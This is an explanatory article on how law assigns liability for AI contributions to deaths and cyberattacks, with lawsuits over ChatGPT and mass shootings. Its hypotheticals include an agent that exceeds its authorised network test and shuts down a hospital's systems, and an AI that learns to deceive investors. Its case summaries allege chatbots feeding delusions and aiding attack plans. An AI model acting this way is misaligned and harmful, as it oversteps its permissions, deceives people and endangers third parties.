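# Legal liability and governance for AI contributions to lethal, cyber and nuclear harms

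## How law divides responsibility for harm

Legal liability is the duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for a harm. Only legal persons, which include companies as well as human beings, can be liable; states answer to one another under international law. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to a death, a cyberattack or a nuclear accident, courts and governments mostly apply rules that predate AI, along with a growing number of statutes written for it. Almost all of these rules place any responsibility on the people and organisations involved with the system.

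Several parties are usually involved when an AI system contributes to harm. The developer is the company that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer is the person or body that puts the system to use in a product, service or operation, and the user is whoever gives it instructions or relies on its output. The victim may never have dealt with any of them, and an insurer may end up paying. The state prosecutes and regulates, and it also buys AI systems for its own police and armed forces. Development can be split among several companies. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, describes a medical diagnosis tool for which one company trains the underlying model, another adapts it, a third prepares the data and a fourth writes the surrounding software, before a healthcare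 provider uses it on patients.

### Why nobody can sue an AI system

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, who hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. AI systems are objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). Dogs are also objects, so a person injured by a dog sues its owner. An AI system likewise cannot own money to pay damages, and a prosecutor can bring charges only once the evidence points to a human or a company.

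Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. English law does not let an AI system take the place of the employee, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with harm that nobody set out to cause. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, a lawyer in the group of experts that advised the drafters, explains that the wrongdoer must be a legal person, which an AI system is not. An employer can therefore be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI tool, but not for the tool itself.

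### One death under four bodies of law

Four bodies of law can apply to the same event.

| Body of law | Who brings the case | What they must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | The victim or the victim's family | Duty, breach, cause and damage | Compensation |
| Criminal liability | A public prosecutor | A forbidden act and the mental element of the offence | Prison or a fine |
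| State responsibility | Usually the injured state | Attribution of the conduct to another state, and breach of an international obligation | An end to the conduct, and reparation |
| Regulation | A public agency | Failure to meet a duty that applied before any harm | Orders or fines |

In a hypothetical case, a security company rents a model from a developer and uses it to build an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using accounts, with little human direction. With a client's consent, an engineer at the company tells the agent to test the defences of the client's network. The agent finds a connection from that network to a hospital in a neighbouring country and, without being told to, follows it and shuts down the hospital's computers. The hospital turns away an ambulance, and the patient inside, who would probably have survived with prompt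 treatment, dies on the longer journey. The security company also works for its own country's armed forces.

The patient's family would most likely sue in negligence, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The family must prove each element on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The hospital plainly owed its patient a duty of care. The security company and the developer had never heard of this patient, but that alone does not defeat the claim against them. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let a woman sue a ginger beer maker over a snail she said was in her bottle, although she had bought nothing from the maker. Courts have not settled how far this principle reaches up an AI supply chain. They look at how close a defendant stood to the victim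 and how much control it had, and the Law Commission points out that in AI supply chains the party closest to the victim may not be the one with the most control. Here the security company was running the agent and could have stopped it. The developer had shaped the agent's behaviour, perhaps decisively, but it did so months earlier and was much further removed from the patient.

Breach depends on what the company and the developer did beforehand, such as whether the company confined the agent to its client's network and whether the developer tested what the model does when a task leads out of bounds. If both took every reasonable precaution, the negligence claim fails, however grave the result. Strict liability does not require proof of fault. Its best-known form covers defective products, where the injured person must prove the defect, the loss, and that the defect caused the loss. In England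 this would probably not help the family. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods, and Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that a system consisting purely of software is unlikely to count as goods. The same model inside a robot would be covered. The Law Commission has said it will review the Act, including the status of software.

Causation has two parts. The first, factual cause, is the "but for" test, which requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The family must show that the patient would have lived had the computers stayed on, and that the computers would have stayed on had the defendant taken proper care. The second point is hard to prove if nobody can say why the agent acted as it did. English judges can relax the "but for" test. They may ask instead whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage.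 Under an exception from *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos, it is sometimes enough that the defendant materially increased the risk.

Proximate cause, which English lawyers usually call legal causation, is the second half. It confines liability to causes close enough to the harm, and in negligence the main test is whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result. An unconnected event in between can also break the chain of causation. In Whittaker's summary, the taskforce thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous, but are likely to be liable for what it does autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The statement also treats the makers of general-purpose models more leniently than careless users or the makers of narrow applications.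 On that approach, the security company is more likely than the developer to be liable in the hospital case, and the claim against the developer depends on whether it could have foreseen this kind of use. If the hospital had installed the agent itself, it could not escape liability by blaming the supplier for a defect, because a British public hospital trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate.

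A civil court measures damages by the victim's loss, but a criminal sentence depends largely on the offender's blame. A prosecutor therefore has more to prove than a civil claimant, and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most offences require a mental element, which may be intent, knowledge, recklessness or, for some offences, negligence. This must be a human's state of mind, because what an AI agent "knew" has no legal weight. To convict a company, the prosecutor must generally find a natural person whose state of mind counts as the company's, or rely on a special statutory rule. The Law Commission gives an example from financial crime. A company lets an AI system write to investors without human checks, and the system learns to make false statements because they increase sales. The offence requires that the company knew the statements were false, or knew they might be and unreasonably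 took that risk. Knowledge is hard to prove because no employee had read the messages. Recklessness may be hard to prove too if the risk looked remote, so the company may have committed no crime.

The hospital case is similar. The engineer intended a lawful test, which rules out murder. A recklessness charge would need evidence that someone saw the danger and went ahead anyway, such as an internal warning about an earlier agent that had strayed. Some legal systems also punish killing by gross negligence, for which a very serious failure of care can be enough. If the prosecution fails, the family can still win its civil suit, which has a lower standard of proof.

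Under international law, the claimant would be the hospital's country, and the claim would be against the country where the security company is based. The usual statement of the rules is a set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. Under these articles, a state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of soldiers and officials count as the state's own, but a private company's acts generally count only if it was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the engineer was working for an ordinary commercial client, the shutdown is probably not the state's act. If the armed forces had ordered the test, the lawyers would argue about exactly what they ordered. The engineer's carelessness, which is central to the negligence claim,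 may matter little here.

A regulator could have acted before the agent ran. Regulation imposes duties in advance, such as testing a system or reporting its faults, and a firm that neglects them is in breach even if no one is harmed. The European Union's AI Act works this way, sorting systems by risk and attaching heavier duties to the riskier ones. An agency might therefore fine the developer for skipping a required test even if the ambulance had arrived in time. If the developer had met every requirement, the agency might have no case against it even though the patient died. The security company could well owe the family compensation and the developer a fine for a missing report, while no one was guilty of a crime and no state was responsible.

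### What AI makes harder

Of the ordinary rules, foreseeability is the hardest to apply to the behaviour of AI systems. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, even though its makers tested it exhaustively. The makers could argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury. But English courts treat even a small risk as foreseeable, and they do not require anyone to have predicted the exact mechanism. It could be enough that a machine moving around a home with a baby in it might hurt the baby. The same reasoning may make everything an adaptive system does foreseeable. If judges accept that AI systems can be expected to behave in unexpected ways, foreseeability will no longer rule out any claim, and liability will depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. If they reject that reasoning, people harmed by new kinds of behaviour may get no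 compensation.

Responsibility is also harder to divide when there are many contributors, particularly if they are in different countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

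Evidence is a separate obstacle. Developers keep technical details as trade secrets, and even with full access an expert may be unable to say why a model produced a given output. Secrecy was a problem before modern AI. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, a man challenged his sentence because the judge had relied in part on a risk score from a program whose method was secret. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge, partly because the score had not been the only factor. A family suing over the hospital death would need costly experts just to find out what went wrong. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using how a system operates as evidence of human fault, without giving the system itself rights or duties. This might make fault easier to prove, but only where the system's operation can be reconstructed.

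Finally, the loss may exceed what any defendant can pay. Insurers have begun to cover the financial cost of chatbot errors, but Tran doubts that private insurance alone could cover the losses from a catastrophe, and notes that the state often has to back the insurers for nuclear accidents.

Sources disagree about how serious these problems are. Tran considers existing liability law structurally unsuited to AI, whereas the UK taskforce concludes that English common law can cope, with some doubt about opaque and highly autonomous systems. Very few AI cases have reached the courts, so the taskforce's conclusion is a well-informed forecast. The Law Commission takes a middle position. It accepts that gaps in liability are possible, but notes that much of the harm people cause also leads to no liability, and considers it more useful to ask whether a particular gap is acceptable. Critics use a stronger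 term, "responsibility gap", for cases in which an autonomous system does serious wrong and no person meets the conditions for blame.

### Proposals to make AI systems legal persons

One suggested remedy is to let the AI system itself be the defendant. Legal personhood is a variable bundle of rights and duties, typically including the power to own property, make contracts and sue. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and enter contracts, so that courts can hold them to account. Alexander and Caviola (2026) explain the reasoning in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*: an agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing either could deter it from breaking the law, whether or not it is conscious. They concede that nobody yet knows whether such incentives would work on an AI system.

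The main objection to personhood is that it would let companies escape liability. In the hospital case, the security company could tell the family to sue the agent, which could not pay unless the law also required it to hold funds or insurance. The Law Commission warns of AI systems serving as "liability shields", and Alexander and Caviola acknowledge this danger. They also warn that an agent with property rights could use them to accumulate wealth and power at everyone else's expense.

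The kind of personhood also matters. Alexander and colleagues distinguish the personhood of companies, which the law creates for convenience and can dissolve, from that of human beings, which the law recognises and cannot simply revoke. They think the law can adequately treat the AI systems of 2025 as objects. They tentatively favour human-type personhood for some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities, arguing that it would keep the law coherent.

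Most proposals about liability are closer to the company model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on maritime law, under which the authorities can arrest a ship and a claimant can sue the ship itself. The paper suggests a similar status for agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keep running indefinitely. Alexander and colleagues, however, see a suit against a ship as a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown, which gives the ship no standing of its own. If they are right, a court could arguably seize an ownerless agent's servers and funds without calling the agent a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dealing with such agents earlier, by barring any agent without a clear owner from registering. An agent that later lost its owner would lose its authority to act when its credentials expired.

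Members of twelve American state legislatures have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted bans. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, as well as in bodies of water, plants and the weather. Liability is a frequent motive. The sponsor of an Ohio bill wants to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, in the words of Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). No American court treats an AI system as a person, so the bans have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from changing that rule on their own. The more serious complaint is about the bans' durability, since none of the bills includes an expiry date or a scientific review, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI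 Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article also reported in June that a challenge to Utah's law, based on the separation of powers, was pending.

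## Lawsuits against AI companies when a user kills

Since December 2025, families and survivors have brought a growing number of American lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, over violence by people who had been using it. Most rely on ordinary negligence and product liability. Because OpenAI both develops the model and deploys it, the supply-chain argument that complicated the hospital case mostly does not apply. The difficulty for plaintiffs is showing why a company should pay for a crime that somebody else decided to commit. None of the main suits appears to have produced a verdict by early December 2026, and most of what follows about the chats is allegation.

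### The main cases

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. In April, families filed seven suits in the federal court in San Francisco. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team read the material and urged management to tell the police, and that management only closed the account. She opened another. OpenAI has admitted banning the first account, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but the claim about the safety team's advice is still an allegation.

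Mediation failed, and witnesses to the shooting brought 30 more suits around the start of September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from the talks (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The location matters because Canadian common law has no strict product liability and caps damages for pain and suffering, and British Columbia's Apology Act would stop a court there from treating Altman's apology as evidence of fault. By early December, the provincial government was among the plaintiffs and the suits were still in California, where Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the shooter's chat logs made public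 over OpenAI's objection (Owen, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 5 December 2026). Most of the redactions will be removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

The Florida case concerns a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025, in which two men died. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, Tiru Chabba, sued in the federal court for the Northern District of Florida on 10 May 2026. She is suing several OpenAI companies and Phoenix Ikner, the student whom prosecutors have charged with the murders. He has pleaded not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The *Complaint* by Joshi's lawyers (Bell, Francis, Sellers and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat logs that Florida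 police obtained. It alleges that, over several months, Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed, asked about suicide and earlier school shootings, and uploaded photographs of guns. He allegedly asked when the student union was busiest and how many deaths would bring national coverage. On the day of the shooting, he allegedly asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the gunman. ChatGPT answered, and no human reviewer saw the exchange.

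OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court does not appear to have ruled on that motion by early December. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed his own federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

The oldest of the main cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two suits followed in December. Adams's estate's suit is in the San Francisco County Superior Court, which has since joined it with a dozen others. Soelberg's estate's suit is in the federal court in the same city, and alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions until he believed that his mother was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause that suit because the state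 case covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he thought there could be different answers to whether the chatbot's design caused the killing and whether it caused the suicide. The ruling was about parallel proceedings and did not decide liability.

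A North Carolina suit from November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had already opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, filed a civil suit against the company and Altman on 1 June 2026. The suit alleges that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing its risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). A deception claim concerns what a company told its customers, so the state could in principle win one without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

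### Duty to strangers

American courts generally don't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. Someone who overhears a murder plan in a bar and tells no one has committed no tort. A plaintiff can overcome this rule by showing that the defendant helped create the danger or had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

Joshi's lawyers argue mainly that the defendant created a danger, using language from *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992). In that case, about a worker whose trenching machine hit a buried power cable, Florida's supreme court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes care to the people inside it. Since *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California has required more than foreseeability to create a duty to protect people from someone else. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs therefore need to show that ChatGPT made the shooter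 more dangerous, and one of their complaints alleges that the model she used, GPT-4o, was "built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". If they can prove only that OpenAI failed to act, they will need to show a special relationship.

OpenAI argues in response to Joshi that it had no means of knowing the gunman's intentions and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi's lawyers say that the conversations taken together would have alerted "any thinking human". Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) considers the questions one at a time and finds each unremarkable. Most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, and a student frightened of school shootings might well ask what would follow one on his own campus. Both readings are selective.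 Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT, including some about homework and hairstyles, and the alarming ones look different in a lawyer's extract than they would have in sequence. Still, the questions allegedly became more specific as the shooting approached, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the alleged facts are true.

Joshi also argues that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty through its stated mission of making AI safe for humanity. That argument is weak. Courts hold people liable for carelessly performing a protective service they have begun, but usually only if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the service. OpenAI's mission statement does not protect anyone in particular. Its practice of reviewing dangerous accounts is closer to a protective service, but the people of Tumbler Ridge had never heard of those reviews, so they could hardly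 have relied on them.

### The flagged account and the Tarasoff rule

The best-known special relationship is between therapist and patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

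In one respect, the Tumbler Ridge allegations are worse for the defendant than the facts of *Tarasoff*. The Berkeley psychologist called the police, whereas OpenAI did not, even though its own reviewers had allegedly concluded that it should. Because those reviewers had read the messages carefully, a court would not have to ask what a careful reader would have inferred from them.

The comparison is weaker on whether the victim was identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) the same court refused to impose a duty on a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so within a day. California's legislature later confined therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Press accounts of the Tumbler Ridge suits describe gun violence and planning but no named target. The logs that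 Corley has ordered released may show whether the shooter mentioned the school. If she did not, California's rule probably would not apply to OpenAI even if it were a therapist. Canadian law is less strict about identifying the victim but places less of a duty on professionals. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999) the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a group as specific enough when it let a psychiatrist disclose a man's plan to murder prostitutes in Vancouver, but the judgment does not clearly require disclosure.

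Another difference is that a therapist meets the patient, can ask further questions, and belongs to a profession with standards for judging danger, whereas OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger and follow company policy. But OpenAI can cut the user off, a power therapists lack.

The *Tarasoff* rule is of little use to Joshi. No one at OpenAI is thought to have read Ikner's messages before the shooting, and the "should determine" half of the rule assumes that a professional is listening. A Florida appeal court also declined to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), although a later statute requires psychiatrists there to report specific and imminent threats to the police. The analogy is strongest where a company has actual knowledge of a threat, and among the main suits only the Tumbler Ridge ones clearly allege that.

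### The privacy cost of reporting users

Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that mandatory reporting laws are necessary. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A legal duty would probably push companies to report well below that threshold, because a needless report would cost them almost nothing, whereas they could owe millions for failing to report a user who later kills someone.

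Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that a service has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning a killing. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would then flag 495 people who are planning a killing and about 500,000 who are not planning one. Human reviewers could clear most of the people wrongly flagged, but only by reading their private conversations, and many of them would be novelists, worried parents or people in despair. Armed police might be sent to the homes of those the reviewers failed to clear.

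Users would also be less candid. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and that treatment, the best protection against violence, would suffer. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, similarly worries that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who most need them.

Lawmakers could limit the duty to threats that a company's staff have actually seen. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to search for them. A similar rule for threats would spare most users from scrutiny, but it would also reward companies that choose not to look. OpenAI, for example, is exposed to liability over Tumbler Ridge largely because it had a safety team that did its job.

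### Breach and defective design

If a court finds a duty, a jury must decide what a careful company would have done. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the reviewers' advice would be strong evidence, though management may answer that nothing looked imminent eight months before the attack. The plaintiffs can also ask how a banned user returned so easily.

In the FSU case, OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and encouraged nothing illegal. This is a strong argument against negligence, since a librarian would not be negligent for telling someone when a student union is busy. Joshi's lawyers reply that ChatGPT had far more information about the user than a librarian would. It had months of conversation with him, and days before the shooting it recalled that he had recently become a Christian. They argue that a system able to recall that could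 have connected his questions about guns with his questions about the campus.

Strict product liability would not require Joshi to prove carelessness, but it applies only to products, and American courts have usually not treated words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Bell and colleagues argue that ChatGPT should be treated like the charts because OpenAI calls it a product on its own website, markets it to millions, and supplies every consumer with the same thing.

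The most relevant ruling so far comes from a suicide case in another part of Florida. A mother sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to AI characters, after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. That helps Joshi with some of her allegations, such as the lack of a route to a human reviewer. Her complaint about what ChatGPT told Ikner is harder to classify, because a chatbot's design consists largely of dispositions to say some things and not others. The decision does not bind the court in Tallahassee. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would settle the matter by classing AI systems as products.

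If ChatGPT is a product, Joshi must show that its design was defective. Under one test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Her lawyers plead both, and list safer alternatives such as filters on questions and answers, software that classifies a user's intent, and automatic escalation to a person. At trial they would have to show that one of these would probably have caught Ikner. OpenAI would surely ask how many harmless users the same measure would also have caught.

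They also plead failure to warn. In product law this means failing to tell people about a product's hazards, and it is separate from any duty to call the police. This is probably the weakest of Joshi's claims. A label saying that ChatGPT might reinforce violent delusions would not have deterred a man planning a massacre, and the victims would never have seen it. Her lawyers suggest that warnings might have led bystanders or the police to intervene sooner, but they don't explain how.

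Negligent entrustment is a more promising claim, at least on the right facts. It covers people who give a dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's supreme court applied it to a shop that sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Joshi argues that OpenAI let Ikner keep his account when his messages showed he was dangerous. Like the rest of her case, this depends on what OpenAI knew, which is disputed. A court would also have to accept that access to software can be entrusted to someone. OpenAI's knowledge is much clearer in the Tumbler Ridge case, but it had banned the shooter, who got round the ban.

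Courts have begun to control access to chatbots. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, and a judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A company that restored a user's access after such an order would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the danger.

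### When a criminal acts in between

Every plaintiff must also prove that the company's conduct made a difference, and Joshi's account shows how hard that is. She alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate a shotgun, but the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman switched to a pistol, so that advice did not kill her husband. The answer about when the student union was busy fits better, since ChatGPT allegedly named weekday lunchtimes and the attack began just before noon. But an FSU student would already know when his own student union filled up. The public-information defence is strongest here, because information that the killer already had, or could have found in a minute, is unlikely to have changed the outcome. Encouragement is harder to find elsewhere, so the defence will be weaker if Joshi can show that months of flattery gave Ikner the resolve to act, though proving what moved him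 may be close to impossible.

A claim based on OpenAI's failure to report a user requires a longer causal chain, because a report would have had to lead the police to act, and their action would have had to prevent the attack. In Florida, the last messages came on the day of the shooting, which left very little time. In British Columbia there were eight months, which was long enough for the police to act but also for other institutions to fail. OpenAI's motions mention local police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools to argue for moving the case, but a jury would hear the same list as an account of who else was to blame.

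Even a proven contribution may not be a proximate cause. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation between an earlier mistake and the harm, unless the earlier conduct was careless because it risked that crime. After a boy shot three girls dead at a Kentucky school in 1997, their parents sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that he had used. A federal appeal court rejected the claims in *James v. Meow Media* (2002), finding his reaction too idiosyncratic for the companies to have foreseen. A game maker sells the same game to everyone and never hears from the player, whereas ChatGPT holds a separate conversation with each user. A company that reads one of those conversations and bans the user will struggle to argue that the user's violence was unforeseeable.

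### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a person defamed on a forum has to sue whoever wrote the post. Congress passed it in 1996, partly because a New York court had exposed the online service Prodigy to liability for moderating its message boards, while services that moderated nothing faced less risk. A duty to report known threats would give companies much the same incentive not to look for them.

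Joshi's lawyers expected OpenAI to claim immunity under the statute, so they argued in advance that the immunity does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and that ChatGPT composes its own replies. Their argument looks right because no other person wrote the answers that Ikner received, although OpenAI could say that the model only recombines what other people wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text might fall outside the immunity, but the court did not decide the point.

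Section 230 applies more directly to the claims about silence, because the user wrote the threatening messages. However, a precedent that binds the federal courts in California favours the Tumbler Ridge families. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), an appeal court let a woman sue a modelling website that allegedly knew rapists were using it to find victims and did not warn her. Her claim did not treat the site as a publisher, because it did not require the site to remove or edit anything. Courts have also been letting design claims proceed despite Section 230. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Her lawyers had challenged the apps' features, not their content.

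Free speech is the more serious defence. The First Amendment limits damages awards as well as statutes, since a large enough verdict can silence a speaker as effectively as a ban. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has told the court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit. Goldman thinks these cases are really about regulating speech, and rejects treating chatbots as defective products.

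Conway refused to dismiss the Character Technologies case on this ground, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She held only that she was not prepared, at that stage, to find that the chatbot's output was speech, so the title slightly overstates her ruling. The free-speech group FIRE supported an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the parties had entered settlement talks by spring 2026, so a higher court may never review her decision.

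Even if ChatGPT's output is speech, speech that helps a killer can sometimes lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and negligence is much less serious than intent. Joshi would do better to emphasize the failure to escalate the conversation, which is an omission by the company regardless of what ChatGPT said.

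### Who pays, and how much

Suppose a jury finds for a family and sets its loss at $10 million, with $4 million for economic loss, such as the victim's earnings, and $6 million for grief and lost companionship. The jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the killer, who has no money, and 30 per cent to the company. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint liability, which lawyers call "joint and several", the family can collect the full amount from either defendant. California applies joint liability to economic loss and several liability to the rest.

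| Rule | Company pays | Family goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | $7 million |
| California's mixed rule | $4 million + 30% of $6 million = $5.8 million | $4.2 million |
| Joint liability | $10 million | Nothing |

The company could try to recover the killer's share from the killer, usually in vain.

Florida adopted several liability for negligence in 2006, which suggests that OpenAI would pay Joshi $3 million on these figures. But the statute exempts actions based on an intentional tort. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), about a man shot in a shop's car park, the state's supreme court held that a business that negligently failed to prevent a deliberate attack could not reduce the damages it owed by assigning some of the fault to the attacker. The legislature reversed that result in 2023, but only for those who own or run property. Joshi is suing Ikner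 for battery in the same action, so OpenAI may have to pay the whole $10 million.

In California, a negligent defendant can have its damages reduced by the attacker's share of the fault, at least for non-economic loss. North Carolina keeps joint liability, which means that any one defendant can be made to pay the full award. British Columbia does the same when the victim was not at fault. If OpenAI succeeds in moving the Tumbler Ridge cases there, it may face smaller awards but have to pay each one in full.

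## Criminal charges over killings in which a chatbot was used

Consulting a chatbot before killing someone does not change the crime. The prosecutor must still prove the forbidden act and the mental element, and help from an AI system alters neither, just as help from a human accomplice would not, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers. Chat logs can make the case easier to prove because they show what the user asked and when. If a man asks when a building is busiest and opens fire there at that hour, his question is good evidence of planning. It is no defence that the chatbot gave him the idea. If it fed his delusions, he may plead insanity, but in Florida that defence requires that he was too ill to know what he was doing or that it was wrong.

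The company is much harder to prosecute because it did not carry out the killing and its employees usually had not heard of the victim. A prosecutor could pursue several theories of liability, which differ mainly in the state of mind they require.

| Route | Mental element | Whose state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | Intent to help the crime succeed | An employee's |
| Employee's crime imputed to the employer | Whatever the employee's offence requires | The employee's |
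| Pooled corporate knowledge | Knowledge | Several employees', added together |
| Manslaughter | Recklessness or, in England, gross negligence | An individual's |
| Britain's Corporate Manslaughter Act | None, but a gross failure of management | Nobody's |

### Helping a killer

An accomplice is as guilty as the killer. Under the federal rule the Supreme Court set out in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), an accomplice must do something to further the crime and must intend to bring it about. Intent is the difficult element to prove. The help can be slight, and advice counts. The prosecutor generally does not have to show that the killer would have failed without it, so OpenAI's point that its answers were available elsewhere is weaker here than in the civil suits.

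Just Security compares two federal prosecutions of companies whose customers were breaking the law. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated government warnings, but gave them the same service as everyone else. The government dropped that case in 2016, four days into the trial. Like FedEx, ChatGPT serves everyone alike. Unlike FedEx, it allegedly gave the Florida gunman specific advice written for him, although software wrote that advice and no employee chose to help him.

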